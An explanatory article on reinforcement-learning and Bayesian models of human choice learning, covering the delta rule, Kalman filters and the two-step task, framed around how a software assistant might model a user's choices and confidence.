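# Reinforcement-learning and Bayesian models of human choice learning as user models

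## Four accounts of how people learn from outcomes

Models of choice learning describe how people change their choices and expectations after seeing the outcomes of earlier choices. Psychologists and statisticians have built such models since the early 1950s, for animals in mazes and for people who choose repeatedly among a few options. The four dominant accounts are now a simple error-correcting rule, model-free reinforcement learning, model-based planning and Bayesian inference. They matter to the design of software assistants because an assistant that anticipates its user relies on some account of how that user learns, even if that account is unstated. An assistant's *user model* is the set of assumptions it uses to predict or interpret a particular person's choices and beliefs.

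Suppose a journalist has two transcription apps, A and B. Every week she puts one interview through one of them, and the transcript comes back either usable (an outcome of 1) or useless (an outcome of 0). An assistant on her computer has a full record of her choices and their outcomes. Before the next interview, it has to predict which app she will open and how sure she would say she is that she has picked the better one.

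A user model has three uses here. It can predict her next choice. It can predict her beliefs, including the success rate she expects from app A and how certain she is of it. It can also help infer her preferences, such as whether she keeps opening app A because she thinks it is more reliable or because she likes its layout. An account that does well at one of these can do badly at another, partly because of its formulas.

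### Predicting a choice and scoring the prediction

Psychologists call her situation a *bandit task*, after the slot machine: a person chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs she can learn only by trying them. Most models of it have two parts. A learning rule turns the record into a value for each option, here Q_A and Q_B, and a choice rule turns the values into probabilities. The usual choice rule is the *softmax rule*, which for two options reads

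P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The values affect her choice only through the gap between them. The parameter β sets how consistently she picks the higher-valued option. At β = 0 she picks each app half the time, whatever she has learned. With a gap of 0.2 in favour of app A, β = 5 gives a 0.73 chance of choosing it and β = 20 gives 0.98. In practice β reflects everything that makes her depart from her best estimate, such as haste, boredom or curiosity about the other app.

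A model's *log-likelihood score* is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the choices the person actually made, with the sign flipped. Lower scores are better. On two-way choices, a model that guesses by giving each option a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A score of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.60 on the choices people made. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If a model gives a choice a 1 per cent chance and the person makes it anyway, that choice contributes 4.6 to the sum before averaging. The best achievable score depends on how random the person's choices are. If the journalist picks app A at random three times in four, a model with exactly the right probabilities still scores 0.56 on average, so a score close to guessing may be close to the best possible.

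Fitting a model means searching for the parameter values that minimise this score. In *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) formulate the search as an optimisation problem and prove that it is not convex, so a search can settle on parameters that are better than any nearby values but not the best overall.

### The delta rule

The simplest learning rule moves an expectation part of the way towards what just happened:

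Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the outcome, r − Q is the *prediction error* (the outcome received minus the outcome expected), and α is the *learning rate*, the fraction of the error by which the expectation moves. This is the *delta rule*. After repeated updates, Q is a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights that are multiplied by 1 − α at each step back. With α = 0.3, the three most recent outcomes have weights of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, starting with the latest, and after ten outcomes less than 3 per cent of the starting expectation remains. The learner stores one number per option and does not record how many outcomes that number is based on.

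Under the plain rule, an option she doesn't choose keeps its value. In a common variant, the value of an unchosen option decays, as if she were forgetting it. Zhu and colleagues use this variant as their basic model, and *Distributed processing for value-based choice by prelimbic circuits* fits it to mouse choices, using a separate rate for forgetting.

The arithmetic of the delta rule was in use before it was interpreted as updating an expectation. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, treated each event in an experiment as an operator that changes the probability of a response linearly. One standard form replaces a probability p with (1 − θ)p + θλ, where λ is the probability towards which the event pushes and θ is how far it pushes. This can be rewritten as p + θ(λ − p), which is the delta rule with a probability in place of an expectation. Bush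 and Mosteller tried the model on verbal learning, avoidance training of dogs, rats in a T-shaped maze and people in a two-choice situation. The model updates a tendency to act, and the learner need not expect anything, so the model can help an assistant predict choices but not beliefs. Their 1955 version distinguished only between good and bad outcomes, and economists later extended it to rewards of any size, as Sun and Li (2025) recount in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*.

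Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the same arithmetic into a theory of what animals learn about signals. Siegel and Allan (1996) recount the history in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*. Leon Kamin had found that an animal which already knows that a light predicts a shock learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, however often the tone and shock occur together. Kamin proposed that animals learn only from what surprises them. Rescorla and Wagner presented their model at a conference in May 1969 and published it in 1972. It captures Kamin's idea by adding up the expectations from all the signals present and computing one shared prediction error. If the light already fully predicts the shock, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing about the tone.

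Siegel and Allan point out that the rule is mathematically the same as the delta rule that trains simple neural networks, and they collect evidence that it also describes human judgement. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower, people learned to diagnose fictitious patients with a common or a rare disease. Patients with one of the symptoms were equally likely to have either disease, but people who saw that symptom diagnosed the rare disease more often. A small network trained with the delta rule makes the same mistake.

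### Choices that lead somewhere first

Many everyday choices lead to a reward only through an intermediate step, which the bandit task leaves out. Suppose each of the two apps sends the recording to one of two speech engines, X or Y, for transcription, shows the engine's name, and later returns the transcript. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes the usual formalism for such problems, which consists of states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. The value of a state is the best available sum of the next reward and the value of the state that follows. Because each value depends on the next, calculating them all directly can take a lot of computation.

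*Model-free learning* avoids the computation. It learns the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, without representing what leads to what:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))

In this formula, s is the present state, a the action, s′ the state that follows, V(s′) the value of the best action there, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 for later rewards. Suppose the journalist expects 0.5 from app A, opens it, and sees that her file has gone to engine X, from which she expects 0.7. No transcript has arrived yet, so r = 0. With α = 0.3 and no discounting (γ = 1), her value for app A still rises to 0.56. The plain Rescorla–Wagner model cannot produce this change because it treats a whole trial as one event. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, counts this among the model's basic failings, since animals learn to respond to a signal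 that has preceded only another signal, never the reward itself.

*Model-based learning* keeps the pieces separate. The learner has a picture of which states each action leads to, and of what those states are worth, and works out the value of an action when she needs it:

Q_A = P(X given A) × V(X) + P(Y given A) × V(Y)

If app A uses engine X for 80 per cent of files and app B uses it for 20 per cent, with engine Y handling the rest, and if engine X succeeds 70 per cent of the time and engine Y 40 per cent, then app A is worth 0.64 and app B 0.46. With β = 5, the journalist opens app A with probability 0.71. She then reads a notice that an update has broken engine X, cutting its success rate to 20 per cent. A model-based learner immediately recomputes the values as 0.24 for app A and 0.36 for app B, and the probability that she opens app A falls to 0.35. A model-free learner has no model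 to recompute from, so she keeps the value she learned for app A from past experience and lowers it only after getting some bad transcripts.

Daw (2016), in *computational mechanisms of decision making*, describes the model-free method as a shortcut that stores the results of a computation that the model-based method carries out step by step through a tree of possibilities. The shortcut takes little computation to use but is slow to correct. For an assistant, the practical difference is which information changes the user's choices. A user who plans will change her next choice in response to news about an engine, while one who relies on stored values will change it only in response to her own transcripts.

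The delta rule can be part of model-based learning, because it can update any numerical estimate, including the probabilities a planner uses. For example, a planner could use it to learn that app A uses engine X for 80 per cent of files. If her next file goes to engine Y, a learning rate of α = 0.3 moves her estimate from 0.80 to 0.80 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.56. *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain* uses such a rule for the probability that a stimulus of one intensity follows another, updating only the estimate for the preceding stimulus, and compares it with a Bayesian way of learning the same probabilities. Finding that a person uses a fixed learning rate is therefore no evidence that she does not plan.

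When each choice leads directly to its outcome, as in the original version of the journalist's problem, there is nothing to plan. The model-free and model-based accounts then reduce to the same two numbers, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Psychologists therefore designed the two-step task, in which the accounts predict different responses to a reward that arrives by an unusual route.

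### The Bayesian observer

A *Bayesian observer* holds a probability distribution over how the world might be and updates it by Bayes' rule. For outcomes that are simply good or bad, the bookkeeping is counting. Her belief about app A's success rate takes the form of a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. If she starts with every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, both parameters start at 1. Each usable transcript adds 1 to a, each useless one adds 1 to b, and the rate she expects is

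a / (a + b)

A different starting distribution represents different earlier experience. Beta(4, 4), for example, describes someone who already thinks rates near one half are more likely and needs more evidence before her estimate moves far from one half.

The counting rule can be written as a delta rule whose learning rate falls as she gathers evidence. Each new outcome moves the expected rate by 1/(a + b + 1) of the prediction error, where a and b are their values before the outcome. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the learning rate is 1/3 for the first transcript, 1/4 for the second, 1/7 for the fifth and 1/100 for the ninety-eighth.

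For graded outcomes, such as the percentage of words the app gets right, the standard Bayesian observer is the *Kalman filter*. It assumes that the app has a true average quality, that each transcript scatters around that average with variance N, and that the average itself may drift between transcripts, with variance D per step. The observer keeps an expectation m and a variance v that expresses how uncertain she is about it. With each outcome r,

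K = (v + D) / (v + D + N)

m ← m + K(r − m)

v ← (1 − K)(v + D)

The middle line is the delta rule with K in place of α. As Gershman explains, this makes the Kalman filter a Bayesian generalisation of the Rescorla–Wagner model. A person's learning rate now grows with her uncertainty instead of staying constant. Each observation lowers that uncertainty, and the possibility of drift raises it again.

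Without drift, uncertainty only shrinks. If she starts with v equal to N, her learning rate goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, much like the counting rule. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* applies this driftless form to people in a bandit task. With drift, the two forces come into balance and the learning rate settles. In balance the variance before each observation, v + D, equals D/K. Putting that into the formula for K and writing q for the ratio D/N gives

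K² + qK − q = 0

A learner who thinks the drift variance is a tenth of the noise variance (q = 0.1) settles at a learning rate of 0.27, and one who thinks the two are equal (q = 1) settles at 0.62. A typical laboratory setting lies in between. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* uses a drift variance of 4 and a noise variance of 16, so the learning rate for an option that someone keeps choosing settles at roughly 0.4.

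A learning rate can therefore reflect either a habit or a belief about how quickly things change. A journalist who moves her estimate of an app's quality 30 per cent of the way towards every new outcome may be following a fixed habit. She may instead be a Bayesian who believes that app quality drifts, with a drift variance of about 0.13 times the noise variance. That belief may be wrong. *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* fits a Kalman filter that assumes drift to people's choices in a task where the payoffs don't drift, because the mistaken assumption reproduces the extra weight that people give to recent rewards.

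The evidence is mixed on whether people lower their learning rate as they grow more certain. In the bandit task of *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people chose less accurately and more variably than a Kalman filter that knew the true settings, and the model resembled them only once it had four free parameters. In *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults*, Kiely, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 120 adults a set of tasks and fitted a model in which the learning rate could either fall or rise with certainty. In a three-option slot-machine task with gains, it fell on average, as the Kalman filter requires. When the same task involved losses, 22 of 53 people updated more when they were confident, and they earned less for it. A Kalman filter cannot produce that pattern at any setting. The "Bayesian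 observer" is therefore a hypothesis about a person, like the other accounts, rather than a description of how careful people learn.

### Five transcripts

Suppose the journalist uses app A five times. The first four transcripts are usable and the fifth is useless. The table shows how expectations change for a delta-rule learner with α = 0.3 who starts at 0.5, and for a Beta observer who starts from Beta(1, 1).

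| Outcome | Delta rule: expected rate | Beta observer: expected rate | Beta observer: learning rate | Beta observer: probability that the true rate is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The two learners' estimates stay close through the first four transcripts, then diverge after the failure. The delta rule gives the failure the same 30 per cent weight as any other outcome, so its estimate drops from 0.88 to 0.62, while the Beta observer counts it as one result among five and drops from 0.83 to 0.71.

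To predict a choice from these estimates, the assistant needs a choice rule, even under the Bayesian account. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* makes explicit that a Bayesian observer on its own models how a person draws inferences but not what she does with them. Under the softmax rule with β = 5 and a value of 0.5 for app B, the delta-rule learner stays with app A with probability 0.87 before the failure and 0.64 after it. For the Beta observer, the probability falls from 0.84 to 0.74.

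### What choices can and cannot tell apart

A single choice does little to separate predictions of 0.64 and 0.74, because it is only a yes or no. If the journalist is a delta-rule learner, a choice at this point favours the right account by an average of 0.026 in log-likelihood. The assistant would need about 114 choices as informative as this one to reach odds of twenty to one, which would take more than two years at one interview a week.

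Some choices distinguish the two learners far better than others. Suppose both have reached an expectation of 0.71 after a long history, which for the Beta observer is 49 successes and 19 failures, and then another failure occurs. The delta-rule learner's expectation falls to 0.50, leaving it indifferent between the apps. The Beta observer's falls only to 0.70, and it stays with probability 0.74. About 24 choices at this point would be enough to tell the learners apart, rather than 114. The predictions of a constant learning rate and a shrinking one differ most after a late failure in a long stable run, so that is the first place for a designer to look if she wants to know which kind of user she has.

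The plain delta rule and a Kalman filter with several causes also differ qualitatively in how they treat things the person did not use in the latest test. Suppose the journalist tries a new microphone together with app A and the transcript is excellent, but she cannot tell which deserves the credit. She then uses the microphone with other software, and the transcript is excellent again. A sensible person now thinks a little less of app A. The plain delta rule leaves app A unchanged, since it was absent from the second test. The Kalman filter lowers it because, given the joint success, the more one of the two contributed, the less the other is likely to have contributed. With starting expectations of 0, starting variances and noise variance all equal to 1, no drift and an outcome of 1 each time, the joint success gives microphone and app 0.33 each, and the second test moves the microphone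 to 0.60 and the app down to 0.20. Gershman lists several findings from animal and human learning with this structure. Such findings count only against the plain delta rule, since Van Hamme and Wasserman, as Gershman notes, extended the Rescorla–Wagner model so that the values of absent signals change too.

Learning models are generally hard to tell apart because each family can adopt features of the other. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, tested how hard it is. Their mice chose between two ports, one of which gave water three times in four and the other never, and the ports swapped roles without warning. The researchers simulated choices from eight models, then fitted all eight to each simulated data set to see how often the model that had generated the data fit best. This method could distinguish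 the Bayesian family from the reinforcement-learning family, but could hardly distinguish models within a family. On the real mice's choices, a standard reinforcement-learning model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fit clearly worse than the Bayesian models. A version that also revised the value of the port the mouse had not chosen closed about two thirds of the gap. The paper cites an earlier study of people in a similar task, in which neither a Bayesian model nor a reinforcement-learning model extended in this way was decisively better.

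Some pairs of models can't be distinguished with any amount of ordinary choice data. A Kalman filter that has settled at K = 0.3 and a delta rule with α = 0.3 make identical predictions for every later choice, as long as the person keeps sampling the option and her choices depend only on expected values. Multiplying all the variances in a Kalman filter by ten also leaves every K unchanged, so we can estimate the ratio of drift to noise from such choices, but not how uncertain the person is in absolute terms. Speekenbrink Lab's *Modeling reinforcement learning (Part II)* (2019), a tutorial that fits a Kalman filter with a softmax rule to human data, discusses this kind of problem as parameter identifiability.

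The delta rule has a milder version of this problem. In the formulation of Zhu and colleagues, where values start at zero, a success k steps back adds αβ(1 − α)^k to the quantity that drives the choice. Just after a first success, only the product αβ matters, so a fast learner who chooses loosely (α = 0.5, β = 3) looks exactly like a slower learner who chooses strictly (α = 0.3, β = 5). They differ only in how the influence of old outcomes fades, which takes a longer record to see. Habit and limited memory can also produce the same choices.

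Much of this hardly matters for predicting the next choice, because if two models give the same probabilities, the assistant can use either. It does matter for inferring preferences. Suppose the journalist is a Beta observer who cares only about the apps' reliability, and the assistant assumes a delta rule with α = 0.3. After the fifth transcript, she stays with app A more often than the assistant's model predicts. The assistant can explain the gap by wrongly inferring a fondness for app A worth about 0.10, as though she would give up ten percentage points of reliability for its other merits. A week earlier, after four successes, it would have wrongly inferred a slight dislike of app A, worth about 0.05. When an assistant has a *misspecified model*, one that assumes a different learning or choice process from the one the person uses, its errors about how the person learns lead to errors about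 what the person likes.

### Where a degree of certainty comes from

The other half of the assistant's task is to estimate how sure the journalist is. The delta-rule account can't provide this, because it gives only an expected rate of 0.62, which could rest on five transcripts or five hundred. *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* (Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene, 2015) makes this point about all models that keep a single estimate for each quantity. It applies equally to a model-based learner who computes values from single estimates of the transition probabilities.

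Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, model confidence by taking the probability that a delta rule with softmax assigns to the person's choice and rescaling it to the confidence scale with two extra parameters, a lower and an upper bound. They had 54 people choose between two slot machines whose average payouts, 40 and 60, swapped every 18 to 22 trials, and rate their confidence before seeing each payout. They then fitted the model separately to the choices and to the ratings. The learning rate averaged 0.94 when fitted to choices and 0.66 when fitted to ratings. The model fitted to ratings was much worse at predicting choices, with a total log-likelihood loss of 164 over 400 trials, or about 0.41 per choice, against 110, or about 0.28 per choice, for the model fitted to choices.

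Ershadmanesh and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because confidence ratings carry over from one trial to the next. Neighbouring ratings have a correlation of about 0.5, and this model can reproduce that only with a slower learning rate. On their reading, the lower rate need not mean that people hold a second, slower estimate of the machines. Parameters that an assistant fits to what a user does may therefore not fit what she reports, even within the same task and session.

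The Bayesian observer needs no such addition, because certainty is part of what it updates. The last column of the table comes from the same two counts as the expected rate. After five transcripts, the observer is 89 per cent certain that app A succeeds more than half the time. *Human confidence judgments reflect reliability-based hierarchical integration of contextual information* uses this quantity, the share of the Beta distribution above one half, as the confidence of an ideal observer judging which of two groups is in the majority. After 49 successes and 19 failures, the expected rate is 0.71, as it is after the five transcripts, but the certainty is above 99.9 per cent. A softmax rule that looks only at expected rates predicts the same choice in both cases, although the journalist should be much more certain in the second.

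A distribution also shows whether a value reflects knowledge or ignorance. In the worked example, app B had a value of 0.5. If the journalist knows that app B works half the time, her certainty that app A is better is 0.89. If she has never tried app B and 0.5 reflects only her ignorance, her certainty is 0.71, because an untried app might turn out to be excellent. The delta rule gives 0.5 in both cases. If her choices depend on her uncertainty, for example if she tries app B because she knows so little about it, they carry some information about her certainty, but inferring it requires a choice rule that specifies how uncertainty affects choice.

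"Without further assumptions" therefore needs a qualification. The Bayesian observer already makes assumptions about the starting distribution and the drift, and these determine its degree of certainty. They don't determine the rating she gives, because she decides where "fairly sure" sits on the scale. Meyniel and colleagues therefore tested whether people's ratings rise and fall with the ideal observer's certainty, and set aside the absolute level.

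Their 18 participants watched or listened to long sequences of two stimuli whose transition probabilities jumped without warning. Every 12 to 18 stimuli, they estimated the probability of the next one and rated their confidence in the estimate. Their estimates followed the ideal observer's more closely than the true probabilities, as one would expect if people infer from the sequence they saw. Their confidence also correlated with the ideal observer's certainty, although their estimates were less accurate than the ideal observer's. Participants did not choose between options for reward, so the experiment bears only on beliefs. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* reports a similar result from a bandit experiment, in which people did make choices and also gave value estimates and confidence ratings. Their value estimates were off by 11 points in the first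 half of each block and 8 in the second, and their confidence in those estimates grew over the same period.

People's confidence also depends on more than the number of good and bad outcomes they have seen. In *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* (Ting, Salem-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), 40 people learned which of two symbols was better, in some pairs to win money and in others to avoid losing it. They chose equally well in both cases but were more confident when they played for gains. This bias was larger when they saw only the outcome of the symbol they had chosen. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* models ratings in the same kind of task as a sum of three things: the previous rating, the difficulty of the choice, and the average value of the pair on offer. A Beta observer accounts only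 for difficulty. To predict how confident the journalist will say she is in app A, the assistant would have to know how confident she said she was last week and whether she sees a useless transcript as a missed gain or a lost afternoon.

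## The two-step task and what it first showed

If the journalist's apps pass each recording to one of two speech engines, a planner and a learner who relies on stored values will usually react to a transcript in the same way. App A mostly uses engine X, so a good transcript from app A is usually also evidence that engine X works well, and both learners go back to app A. They react differently when the good transcript came from the engine that app A seldom uses. The two-step task is an experiment that produces dozens of such cases in a session.

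### How the task works

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task. On each trial, a person first chooses between two options, A and B, each marked with an arbitrary symbol. Option A leads to one coloured screen, X, 70 per cent of the time and to another, Y, 30 per cent of the time. For option B, the percentages are reversed. Each screen offers a choice between two further options, and each of these four has its own chance of paying out. After the second choice, the person sees either a pound coin or a zero.

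The 70/30 routes stay fixed throughout. Daw and colleagues told participants this, and that each first option led mainly to one of the two screens, but left them to find out which. The four payout chances, however, drift. After every trial, each moves up or down by a small random amount (standard deviation 0.025), bouncing back if it reaches 0.25 or 0.75. If the chances were fixed, people could settle on a favourite and stop learning, and their choices would then reveal little about how they learn.

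The second choice requires no planning, as in a bandit task, so both kinds of learner track the four payout chances with a delta rule. They differ only in how they value A and B.

### A reward by the rare route

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The person picks A, reaches screen Y by the rare route, picks an option there and wins. Both learners raise that option's value from 0.5 to 0.75.

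A model-free learner also credits the first choice that led to the win, regardless of the route between them. Her value for A rises to 0.75, while B stays at 0.50.

A model-based learner recomputes A and B from the routes and the best option on each screen, which is now worth 0.50 on screen X and 0.75 on screen Y:

Q_MB(A) = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q_MB(B) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

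She won after choosing A, and the win makes her prefer B, because B is the better way back to screen Y.

Most people's choices lie somewhere between these two. The *hybrid model* therefore lets a person run both calculations and mixes the results using the model-based weight w:

Q(A) = w × Q_MB(A) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(A)

With w = 0.39, A is worth 0.68 and B 0.57, and the softmax rule with β = 5 gives a 0.64 chance of repeating A. With w = 0.76, the values are 0.62 and 0.63, and the chance falls to 0.48. The table gives the probability of repeating A after each of the four possible trial outcomes, always starting from equal values.

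| After choosing A | Model-free (w = 0) | w = 0.39 | w = 0.76 | Model-based (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common route, reward | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Rare route, reward | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Common route, no reward | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Rare route, no reward | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The two bottom rows are identical because a planner values a screen by its better option. If one option fails, the other is still worth 0.5, so the screen's value doesn't change. The route matters after a failure only if the failed option was the favourite on its screen. Suppose the option she tried on screen Y had stood at 0.7 and all the others at 0.5. Before the failure, B was worth 0.64 to her and A 0.56. The failure lowers the favourite to 0.35, so screen Y is now worth 0.5 and B loses its lead. A failure by the rare route has therefore improved A's standing relative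 to B. Over a whole session, a planner tends to repeat her first choice after a common-route win or a rare-route loss, and to switch after a common-route loss or a rare-route win. Statisticians call this an interaction between reward and route. A model-free learner shows only a plain effect of reward.

Two further parameters affect these predictions. The full model-free rule updates the first choice in two ways:

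Q(A) ← Q(A) + α(Q₂ − Q(A)) + αλ(r − Q₂)

Q₂ is the value of the second option before the outcome, and λ sets how much of the final surprise directly updates the value of the first choice. The worked example uses λ = 1. With λ = 0.57, the median Daw and colleagues found, the model-free value of A rises only to 0.64, and a person with w = 0.39 repeats A with probability 0.56. The other parameter is perseveration, a bonus for whichever option the person chose last time. At the median estimate of 0.11, it brings the probability back up to 0.69. An assistant that had only a user's model-based weight would still predict her next choice poorly.

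An assistant that assumes its user is a pure planner will also misread her preferences if her weight is 0.39. After the rare-route win, it predicts that she will lean towards B by 0.10. She leans towards A by 0.11 instead, so it wrongly infers that she has a liking for A worth 0.21. The hybrid model contains three values for A (0.75, 0.575 and their mixture, 0.68), and it does not specify which one she would report if asked what she believes A is worth. Daw and colleagues recorded choices and brain activity but did not ask participants for estimates.

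### What the first participants did

Seventeen healthy adults completed 201 trials each in a brain scanner, after 50 practice trials with different symbols. Daw and colleagues began by looking at whether people repeated their first choice from the previous trial, without assuming any learning model. People repeated it more often after a reward, which rules out pure planning, and the effect of reward depended on the route, which rules out pure model-free learning. They also tended to repeat that choice regardless of reward or route. The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people, and its interaction with route was reliably positive in 10. Seven people showed both patterns, and the other ten showed only one.

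The researchers then fitted the hybrid model to each person. The median weight was 0.61 for model-free values and 0.39 for model-based ones, and the middle half of the group had model-based weights between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixture described the group better than either pure strategy did. When the researchers allowed different people to follow different models, they estimated that 48 per cent were mixed learners and 18 per cent were pure model-free learners, with the rest spread over a pure planner and two restricted mixtures. The median log-likelihood loss was 201 over roughly 400 choices, or about 0.50 per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The researchers fitted the model to these same choices, so the loss does not measure how well it predicts held-out ones.

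Seventeen people is a small sample, but the basic pattern has held up in larger ones. *Arbitration between model-free and model-based control is not affected by transient changes*, with about a hundred participants, finds a large effect of reward and a large interaction.

In the brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that a blend of model-free and model-based prediction errors explained activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, better than model-free errors alone did. The blend was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. Most researchers had thought that this activity, which rises and falls with prediction errors, reflected only model-free learning. The result counts against two separate systems that compete only at the moment of choice. One possibility Daw and colleagues suggest is that planning helps train the stored values, so that a person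 can later act on the results of a plan without planning again. Such a user would be hard for an assistant to classify, because she would look model-free from one choice to the next while acting on values she had once worked out by planning.

The hybrid formula has a weakness in that it simply adds the two values. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, tested this on four data sets with 553 usable participants. They expected planning to take over when the two calculations favoured different options. Instead, the influence of planning fell as the two calculations disagreed more about how much better one option was. They could not fully separate this effect from that of how far apart the options were within each calculation, because the two quantities are correlated. If the result is right, a constant weight overstates planning in the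 cases where it matters whether the user plans. The constant weight is still a standard baseline, though. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with three parameters: a learning rate, a softmax parameter and w.

### Why planning barely paid

People might mix strategies because planning is hard, or because it earns them little. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated learners on the original task with weights on planning from 0 to 1 and a wide range of learning rates and softmax parameters. They found that the learners' earnings hardly changed with the weight.

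Choosing well at the first stage earned little extra reward. If the payout chances are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the best option on screen X and the best on screen Y differ by about 0.13 on average. Choosing the right first option instead of the wrong one raises the chance of reaching the better screen from 0.3 to 0.7, which adds 0.4 × 0.13, or about 0.05 rewards per trial. Someone who chooses at random at the first stage is right half the time, so even a person who knew all four chances would gain only about 0.03 rewards per trial over the random chooser, or about five rewards in the whole session.

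Real planners gain less than that, because they have to learn the chances. Kool and colleagues traced the problem to five features of the design. The payout chances are too similar, and they drift so slowly that stored values can keep up. The rare routes often take a planner to the screen she did not want. The second choice lets everyone make up for a poor first one, since most screens offer a decent option. Each outcome is either a win or nothing, so it gives little information about the option's value. Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, had reached a compatible conclusion through theory and simulation, finding that model-free learning falls furthest behind when rewards change fast and contain little noise.

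Kool and colleagues changed all five features at once. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a purple one. Each planet has a single alien, who gives between −4 and +5 points, and the number drifts quickly. Because there are no rare routes, the task instead separates the learners by whether they apply what they learned from one pair to the other. Suppose a participant expects 1 point from every ship, takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and gets 5. With a learning rate of 0.5, she now values the red planet at 3. If the next trial shows the second pair, a planner also values the red-planet ship in that pair at 3, because it goes to the same place. A model-free learner still values it at 1, because she learned nothing about that ship from the first trial.

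Perfect knowledge of the payoffs would now earn about 1.5 points more per trial than choosing at random, because two payoffs spread evenly over a nine-point range differ by 3 points on average. In the simulations, fixing any single feature of the old task did little, but fixing all five made the average link between planning and earnings about 230 times as strong. The increase is so large partly because the original link was very close to zero.

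The researchers then recruited 406 people online, assigned roughly half to each version for 125 trials, and analysed data from 381 of them. The table shows the results.

| | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 197 | 184 |
| Median model-based weight | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between weight and earnings | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted earnings per trial at w = 0 | 0.52 | 0.58 points |
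| Predicted earnings per trial at w = 1 | about 0.52 | 1.25 points |

People who planned more in the redesigned task earned more, and on the fitted line a pure planner earns more than twice as much as a pure model-free learner. This is a correlation across people, and attentive participants may plan more and also earn more for other reasons. The simulations are better evidence that planning itself increases earnings, because only the weight on planning changes in them.

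In the original task, one standard criterion for comparing models favoured the mixture. Another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured pure model-free learning, and Kool and colleagues kept the mixture for consistency with earlier work. Both criteria favoured the mixture in the redesigned task, but there the pattern of repeated choices no longer shows which strategy a person used. A planet that gives high rewards now has usually done so for a while, so a model-free learner will have found the right ship in each pair separately, and she looks as if she had transferred what she learned from one pair to the other. The weight given to each strategy therefore comes entirely from the fitted model. Kool and colleagues checked the method by simulating 200 learners with known weights and estimating those weights from their choices. The true and estimated weights correlated at 0.68,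 so a session of this length gives only a rough estimate for one person.

The model also didn't predict how people behaved when they met the other pair of ships on the trial after a reward. They returned to the rewarded planet less often than even a pure model-free learner would have. Kool and colleagues suspect that people forgot, because the task has six things to keep track of and more time passes between encounters with the same pair. A low fitted weight could therefore come from a user who can plan well but doesn't remember what she saw.

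### When people plan

Participants planned more in the version where planning paid, although nobody told them that it would. The account that Kool and colleagues built on this treats planning as an expense. A person keeps a running sense of how much she earns when she plans and how much when she relies on stored values, and plans if

(average reward from planning) − (average reward from stored values) > cost of planning

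Planning takes time and attention that she could have used for other things. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) collect the evidence for this in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. In one experiment, people did the original two-step task while sometimes holding two numbers in memory for a second test. Their choices showed almost no sign of planning on the trials with numbers to remember. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation that disrupted a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in effortful control made people more model-free.

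The redesigned task alone does not establish that people weigh mental effort against reward, because it also introduced negative points and fixed routes. Either change might prompt people to think harder, whether or not doing so earned them more points. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, therefore varied the stakes. At the start of each trial, participants saw whether its points would count once or five times. *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood* uses the same scheme with children, for whom four pieces of treasure are worth 4 points on an ordinary trial and 20 on a high-stakes one.

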